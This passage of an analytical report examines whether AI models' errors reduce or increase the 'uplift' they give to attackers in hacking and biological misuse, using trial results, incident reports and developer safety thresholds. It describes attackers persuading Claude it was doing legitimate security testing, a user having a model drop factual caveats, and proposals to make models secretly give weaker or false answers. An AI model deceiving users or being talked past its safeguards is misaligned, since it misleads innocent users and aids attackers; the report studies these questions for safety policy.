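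AWS believes an operation this large would previously have needed a much bigger and more skilled team. If so, uplift was large on easy targets and close to zero on hard ones. The attackers probably couldn't have broken into the hard targets without AI either, so bad advice could hardly have worsened their results there. Failing often also did them little harm, because they were searching the whole internet for weak targets and did not need any particular one.

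### Attackers who build in checks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its hacking cases include no complaints about invented findings. Newer models may invent fewer findings, attackers may now catch more of the errors automatically, or Anthropic may not have mentioned the problem this time.

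Several groups had built checks into their systems. One re-tested every reported way into a network before recording it. Another told its AI agents to provide evidence for their claims and tested attacks on its own copies of the targeted products. A French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, used AI agents to vet findings from different models and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. How much the vetting helped is unknown.

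In the uplift formula, such checks lower q, the chance that wrong advice replaces a right answer, even if the attacker knows little about the subject. They work best against false claims of success, and less well when the AI overlooks a weakness, because the attacker then has no claim to test.

The recorded case in which an AI error is most likely to have held back misuse is a rocket test by a group in northern Yemen. The group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic doesn't give the cause. Claude's code may have been faulty, but a faulty part or a mistake in assembly could also have caused the failure. Anthropic's safeguards had also blocked many of the group's requests, which may have left gaps in the software.

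False statements don't hinder some kinds of misuse. In a propaganda operation tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Several surveillance operations used Claude to sort people by their political views, where a mistake can harm someone other than the user, such as a person wrongly labeled a dissident.

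### Accurate answers about poisons

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

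OpenAI banned the users but reportedly did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers users to law enforcement when it considers a threat credible, and that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that ChatGPT gave some users detailed instructions, which employees considered simple enough for a teenager taking biology at school.

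These accounts don't describe the errors in the other answers or give the share that were accurate, but they are evidence against the idea that chatbots always get dangerous questions wrong. CybersecAsia calls the answers "workable", which goes further than the evidence, because the experts judged written answers and there is no report that anyone followed them. An accurate answer can still leave out an essential step. An answer with a few mistakes may also be good enough for a simple task.

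Even a perfect answer does not establish uplift if the user could have found it elsewhere. Pearl argues that, for now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots. In Pearl's example, reported by The New York Times, members of the armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and used them in a successful attack. Pearl thinks a good book on the subject would probably have helped them too.

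Anthropic's September report includes five biology cases, all involving working scientists. Their research could have dangerous uses, and they or the services they used had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, but the company doesn't assert that they intended harm. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on bird flu. Safety filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. Uplift was small because the models could do little expert work, and the account contains no sign that false advice held the researcher back.

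In another case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The report doesn't assess the draft for scientific mistakes, so it could be anything from a sound research plan to a persuasive description of experiments that would fail.

### Why cases can't measure uplift

Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same crime with help from AI and 10 succeed. Uplift is positive if 5 of the 1,000 would have succeeded without AI, and negative if 20 would have. Investigators would find the same 10 crimes in both cases and, without a control group, could not tell which case they were in. Meta's hacking trial, despite its flaws, did record how its participants performed without AI.

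Anthropic's September report uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But Anthropic has to estimate what the same people would have done without AI, usually from how many skilled workers such an operation once required. That may be reasonable when one person does the work of a team, but it is still a guess. Experts guessed badly when they forecast how much AI would help METR's developers and Active Site's novices.

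The public record is also missing many cases, including those of some successful attackers who are never caught. AWS learned so much about its case because the attackers had left their plans and their victims' data on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers might have left little to find, and they may also be better at catching an AI's mistakes.

Failures are also missing from the record. If a chatbot gives someone bad instructions and they give up, there is usually no crime to investigate. Negative uplift is therefore especially hard to see in lists of incidents, which mostly cover people who got far enough to attract attention. Anthropic also chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical.

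An AI company usually sees only what people do with its own models. If someone takes Claude's advice to another chatbot and gets it corrected there, Anthropic may see the error but not the correction. The attackers in the AWS case used models from at least two companies.

Companies also have reasons to make their products look good. An AI developer may want its model to seem powerful, its safeguards to seem effective, or both. AWS doesn't name the AI services in its case, so it wasn't openly reporting on its own product, but it sells security tools and recommends several in the same post. Journalists revealed the ChatGPT case, relying partly on current and former employees of AI companies. That makes the account less dependent on OpenAI, but outsiders can't check the exchanges.

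### Fast and slow feedback

A hacker who tries a wrong password learns within seconds that it failed. An AI agent can often see the failure and try something else without asking anyone. In a laboratory, a person may have to wait days or weeks for a result, then notice what went wrong and describe it to the AI.

If each suggestion from an AI has an independent 20% chance of working, finding one that works takes five tries on average. That is five minutes if each try takes one minute, but ten weeks if each try is a two-week laboratory experiment. Someone with only eight weeks in the laboratory could make four tries and would have a 59% chance that at least one worked. The same error rate therefore wastes far more time in the laboratory.

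People can also build on a mistake before they discover it. In a job with four week-long stages, an error in the first stage wastes at most a week if it shows up immediately, but four weeks if it shows up only at the end. The person then still has to find out which stage went wrong.

A quick test result helps people fix an error only if it also points to the cause. The group in Yemen knew at once that its rocket test had gone wrong, but not why. Many of Active Site's novices got quick test results but still ended up with the wrong pieces of DNA.

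Computing also has slow and silent failures. If an AI wrongly reports that a network has no weaknesses, no error message will reveal the mistake. Trying again can also expose the attackers. In the 2025 campaign, they convinced Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, but the activity went on for so long that Anthropic detected them.

No public biology case shows what happened when someone used an AI's wrong advice in a laboratory, so the evidence that errors set people back more there comes from trials. An expert can sometimes spot a mistake by reading the answer, before running an experiment. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes a scientist who tested Google's Deep Research, an AI research tool, by asking for a dangerous protocol. He could tell from reading the answer that it was not fully accurate. A novice with the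 same answer might find out only when the experiment failed.

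## Whether errors hold back misuse

Some people take comfort in AI's mistakes. If a chatbot gives a would-be attacker bad instructions, and the attacker can't tell, the attack should fail. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The harmful task has many steps, and every essential one has to go right.
2. The model gives wrong advice on some of them.
3. The user can't tell which advice is wrong.
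4. Nobody finds and fixes the error in time.
5. Without AI, the user would have done at least as well.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack. Without AI, 2 of them would succeed, and with error-free advice 50 would. If premises 1 to 4 are true, the model's errors reduce the 50 to, say, 10. The errors stop 40 attacks, but uplift is only reduced, because 8 more attacks succeed than would have without AI. Uplift is negative only if fewer than 2 people succeed with AI. Premises 1 to 4 don't establish that, because they don't cover how people would do without AI. Only premise 5 covers that. Uplift is zero if people would have done equally well without AI, and negative if they would have done better.

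A company's policy of keeping attackers away from its AI model lowers the risk if the model helps them at all, even if it helps less than it could. If using the model makes attackers less likely to succeed, the same policy raises the risk.

### People who need help can't check it

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, makes the best case that AI errors hold back misuse. The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports her point that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad, and calls this the "paradox of uplift". An expert could catch the bad advice but has less need for the model's help. The article also quotes Joe Torres, a researcher on Active Site's laboratory trial, who said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were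 wrong".

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even perfect instructions leave out much of what people need to know. Soviet scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon, then sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The staff there couldn't produce the weapon until a team from the institute came to work alongside them, and they needed three more years to adapt the method to the plant. The effort took five years, although the people involved were trained and had state support.

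Secrecy makes such problems worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that, to avoid detection, covert programmes typically organise themselves in ways that hinder learning. An attacker who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may have no colleague to ask about it.

Attackers may also be impatient. Righetti estimates that roughly half of them keep going each time the effort required doubles. Of those willing to spend a month, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months and 8% for a year. An error that delays attackers by three months could therefore end many attempts.

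But the same estimates show that errors can stop many people even when AI increases the number who finish. If error-free AI cut a year's work to three months, the share of people who last long enough to finish would rise from 8% to 32%. If errors then added three months, the share would be 16%, half what it would be with error-free AI but still twice what it would be without AI.

### How well the premises hold

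Difficult attacks can succeed even though they have many steps. As a rough check on his estimates, Righetti supposes a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% chance of a mistake at each, a rate he borrows from surgery. The chance of completing all 14 without a mistake is about 65%. He warns that this calculation tends to overstate the chance of failure, because someone who has done ten steps correctly is probably good at the eleventh. If the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step were 20%, the chance of success would be about 4%. The argument that errors hold back misuse therefore depends on frequent errors as well as many steps, and it has little force for simple crimes. Experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers about poisons accurate, and attackers using AI broke into hundreds of devices that had weak passwords.

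Current models make serious mistakes on difficult biology. Every protocol in Anthropic's trial with Claude Mythos Preview contained critical failures. But an error matters only if it falls on a step the person needs help with. For example, a trained biologist may ask a model about one unfamiliar technique and ignore everything it says about the rest.

Novices often can't tell which advice is wrong, as the many unworkable choices of DNA in Active Site's trial suggest. This is less true of people with some training. The Economist reports that Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is among the researchers who worry particularly about people with some expertise.

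Even a novice can challenge a model without knowing the right answer, by asking what could go wrong or comparing its answer with a published method. Mythos 5.1 readily revised its plans when people objected, so routine objections might remove some errors. They might also make the model abandon a correct step, so objecting works best for someone who can use another source to check which answer is right.

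Whether anyone fixes the error in time depends on the task. Feedback is usually faster in hacking than in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, many novices still had the wrong materials in their last attempt, but the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer.

The claim that people would have done at least as well without AI has the least support. Active Site's trial found no clear difference, and novices with AI clearly did better than those without it on biology tasks done at a computer.

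Bad advice also can't do more than reduce people's chance of success to zero from what it was without such advice. Righetti puts that starting chance of making a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory at about 20% for people with PhDs in laboratory biology and 1% for science graduates.

Negative uplift is most plausible when a skilled person gives up a good plan for a bad one. For example, an attacker with a workable plan could do worse by following one of the needlessly complicated suggestions that experts noticed in Mythos Preview. No trial has shown how often this happens. It would be a poor safeguard, because the same attacker could ignore the suggestion and use the model only to save time.

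### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Those who doubt that AI will help novices often point to tacit knowledge rather than to AI's errors. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes several kinds. Individuals build up skills they may not know they have. Teams share knowledge that no member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits also affect whether its experiments work. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera also stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work requires.

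SecureBio's scientists reply that this lumps easy skills together with hard ones. Jia and colleagues, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, estimate how long different skills take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
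| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no guide describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Expert judgement is hard to acquire, but an attacker may not need it. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year. Amateurs have also learned them at home and in community laboratories. They add that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of user error.

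Students usually have teachers, working equipment and methods already tested in the same room. The degree figures therefore show that many people can learn with support, but they are weaker evidence about a person working in secret. SecureBio's own table is also consistent with AI errors mattering. A false instruction can cause a failure that no guide describes, and diagnosing such failures takes years of experience. However, a beginner needs no special skill to compare the instruction with a published method, and may notice that the two conflict.

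The Soviet example has limits too. The plant in Kazakhstan had to produce a weapon in quantity, which differs from the basic laboratory work that SecureBio discusses. Critics in Righetti's review object that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle to reproduce a known pathogen outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

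This dispute affects how much protection AI errors could provide. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 novices have the practical skill to carry out perfect advice. Errors in the advice could stop at most those 5, because the other 995 would fail anyway. If 300 had the skill, errors could stop up to 300. So if tacit knowledge stops nearly all novices, AI errors add little protection. If SecureBio is right that the basic skills are easy to learn, errors may be stopping many more people, and better models would remove that protection.

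Active Site's trial fits SecureBio's view better for the tasks it tested, since many novices failed because of a choice that needed no manual skill. But the trial gave participants a working laboratory and did not test the later stages of making a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that assessments should cover all of those stages, because each needs different expertise and can ruin the work done before it.

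### When AI draws in more attempts

Even if AI lowers each attacker's chance of success, it can increase the number of successful attacks by leading more people to try. Suppose 1,000 people would make an attempt without AI, and 2% of them would succeed. AI lowers the success rate to 1.5% but triples the number of attempts:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 1.5% |
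| Expected successes | 20 | 45 |
| Expected failures | 980 | 2,955 |

Uplift is −0.5 percentage points, but expected successes rise to 2.25 times their original number. A one-third increase in attempts would be enough to cancel out the fall in the success rate, and any larger increase would make the public less safe.

Failed attempts can also hurt people, for example if someone poisons themselves, exposes a neighbour or starts a fire. If 1 in 100 failures injured somebody, the number of failures causing injury would rise from about 10 to about 30. Bad advice about safety might also make failures more dangerous to bystanders, whereas an error in method may only waste time.

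Nobody has measured whether AI draws in more attackers. In one modeled scenario, Righetti assumes that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and planning would double the yearly rate of attempts among science graduates, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and leave the rate among biology PhDs unchanged. The graduates' laboratory success rate also rises from 1% to 11% in that scenario. If errors canceled all of that gain, twice as many graduates would still succeed as without AI, because twice as many would try. Errors would have to cut the success rate to 0.5%, half the rate without AI, to bring the number of successes back to its original level.

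Flawed AI could plausibly encourage attempts at misuse. People in several experiments became more confident when they used AI, even when it was wrong. A would-be attacker who receives a detailed plan has no reason to be discouraged until something fails.

AI could also reduce harm by leading people into hopeless projects. Righetti suggests that many attackers give up on biological weapons because easier methods exist. Someone who spends a year on a chatbot's unworkable plan isn't using an easier method in that time, and the police have longer to notice. But the person may change methods after failing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its biological attacks, then killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Whether bad advice saves lives depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which an AI company rarely knows.

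### How errors count in Anthropic's threshold

Model errors already affect an important decision under Anthropic's safety policy, which has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

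In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, citing the model's weaknesses. It rarely produced new ideas and tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. It did not account for how errors add up over a long project. It also wrote plans that ignored stated limits, such as the available laboratory space and staff, and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch.

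This reasoning is sound, because an adviser whose work needs checking by a specialist can't fully replace the specialist. But falling short of CB-2 doesn't imply that a model's uplift is negative, or even small. Three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 also fell short, but said it could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success.

Anthropic also did not treat the errors as a safeguard. It assumed that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 despite them. It restricted access to the model's advanced biology skills, as it had with Mythos 5, although it judged that neither model had reached CB-2.

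An outside review of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short, but criticised how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. The judgement depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of the evidence on chemical and biological risks. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. With so few raters, adding or removing one could noticeably change the overall result.

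The weaknesses may also depend on the user. Anthropic found that better prompts and supporting software partly fixed them, though the lack of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained. It also acknowledged that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help from a model. Testers can therefore run into errors that a more skilled user would have avoided, and a company that counts those errors as limits on the model will underestimate the risk.

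Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) argues that Anthropic sets its thresholds too high, and that Mythos 5 has probably created the danger CB-2 was meant to detect, even if the model doesn't meet the formal definition. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the two best teams were generalists, and they did in 16 hours what would otherwise have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. For a team that can correct the model's mistakes, that speed may matter more than whether the model could replace a specialist.

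How much errors matter also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the current one focuses on whether the model can substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but an error-prone model that makes expert teams much faster seems closer to meeting the earlier wording than the current one.

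*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would account for errors better, because if a model reliably removes one bottleneck, its mistakes on other steps don't hold back a team that already knows how to do them.

### Whether the effect will last

Any protection that AI errors provide against misuse weakens as models improve. Torres told The Economist that newer models seem less likely than those in Active Site's trial to invent the kind of plausible but wrong answers that misled the trial's novices. An attacker can also choose among models, so the protection depends on how often the best model they can get makes mistakes.

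A newer model can make more errors than its predecessor. In Anthropic's tests on factual questions without web search, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its overall score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Models that are accurate on average can still fail occasionally on easy tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average score of those five fell to 85.8%. When one right answer out of those 16 was enough, all five scored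 100%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. A long project is therefore less likely to contain an error than simple multiplication suggests, but a project that includes a task the model is weak at may fail every time.

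Asking a model the same question again can expose only some of its errors. Across the models Kelly and colleagues tested, roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model sometimes got right, where a second attempt could produce a conflicting answer, and the rest came from questions it got wrong every time. Asking a different model doesn't always help either, because models from different companies often failed the same question. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

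The wrong answers seldom came with a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so the warnings may not help users tell wrong answers from right ones.

The exam can't measure how often models give wrong laboratory advice, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already failed. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. This could matter to a novice who sends a model a photo of a failed experiment, but much less to someone who asks for a computer program.

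Reliability is also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored 49.7% on the strict measure, and Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 73.7%. A risk assessment based on the September model's inconsistency would have been out of date within about ten weeks.

If people check less as errors become rarer, they can miss more errors, but only while the model still makes more errors than they used to miss. Suppose an older model gives wrong advice 10% of the time and the user catches nine out of ten errors, so 1% of its advice is wrong and goes unnoticed. If a newer model is wrong less than 1% of the time, the user will miss fewer errors even without checking anything.

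More unnoticed errors don't necessarily mean less uplift, because a newer model also gives correct advice more often and its user spends less time checking. The extra unnoticed errors could outweigh those gains in a task that fails after a single mistake, but probably wouldn't in a task with quick feedback.

AI agents also weaken the argument. The paradox of uplift depends on the user having to notice a bad answer, but an agent like the one that solved the hacking challenges can test much of its own work. In a laboratory, someone still has to handle the materials and observe what happens, so errors will probably remain an obstacle there for longer.

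### Leaving or planting errors on purpose

If errors stop some attackers, a developer might consider leaving the errors in place, or even training a model to give false answers to dangerous questions. An attacker who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but may waste months on a convincing false answer.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had arranged for the model to give weaker answers, without the user knowing, when it detected certain requests for help with building advanced AI. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its restrictions on biology and cybersecurity instead openly moved users to a less powerful model.

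Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction would be much better.

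Mowshowitz concludes that openly limiting ten times as many requests would do less damage than keeping the limit hidden. He explains that people can test which requests set off a visible limit and then reword them, so the company has to block a wider range of requests, which affects more legitimate users. A hidden limit can be narrower, which was a real argument for secrecy, but it also makes people suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd, and many more people will worry about it than it ever affects.

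Planted errors would be worse than weakened answers, because a person may act on a false statement. They would also reach many people who mean no harm. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology, and 10 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches 9 of the attackers but also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. If everyone flagged got false answers, more than 1,000 innocent people would be misled for each attacker deceived.

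Real filters catch many innocent people. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic announced an update that cut the number of times biology questions moved users to a weaker model by about 85%. The company expected the change to be most noticeable on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a laboratory result or a symptom means. Before the update, people who asked such questions might have got the weaker model, but if Anthropic had planted errors instead, some would have got false medical information.

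A planted error subtle enough to fool an attacker can also fool a nurse or a vaccine researcher. The attackers most likely to notice it are experts, who also have the best chance of success. Once people knew that a company planted errors, attackers would check its answers against another source, while ordinary users who trusted the company would be less likely to check.

A known error that a developer leaves in place harms the person who relies on it as much as a planted one would. A developer can reasonably decide not to improve a model's skill in a dangerous area such as weapons, and the honest way to do this is to have the model decline or answer "I don't know." A developer that knows its model gives confident false answers, and keeps quiet because they might hinder an attacker, is deceiving everyone else who asks.

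Deliberately giving a user false answers is easiest to defend when an AI company has strong evidence that the user is planning an attack. Computer security teams already use decoys to waste intruders' time. Even with strong evidence, though, the company would be guessing how the person would use a false answer, and the answer could cause an accident. Banning the account and telling the police carries less risk to bystanders.

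Restrictions that users know about also allow exceptions for people who need accurate answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. A biologist whose question Fable refuses at least knows to apply for Mythos or look for the answer elsewhere.
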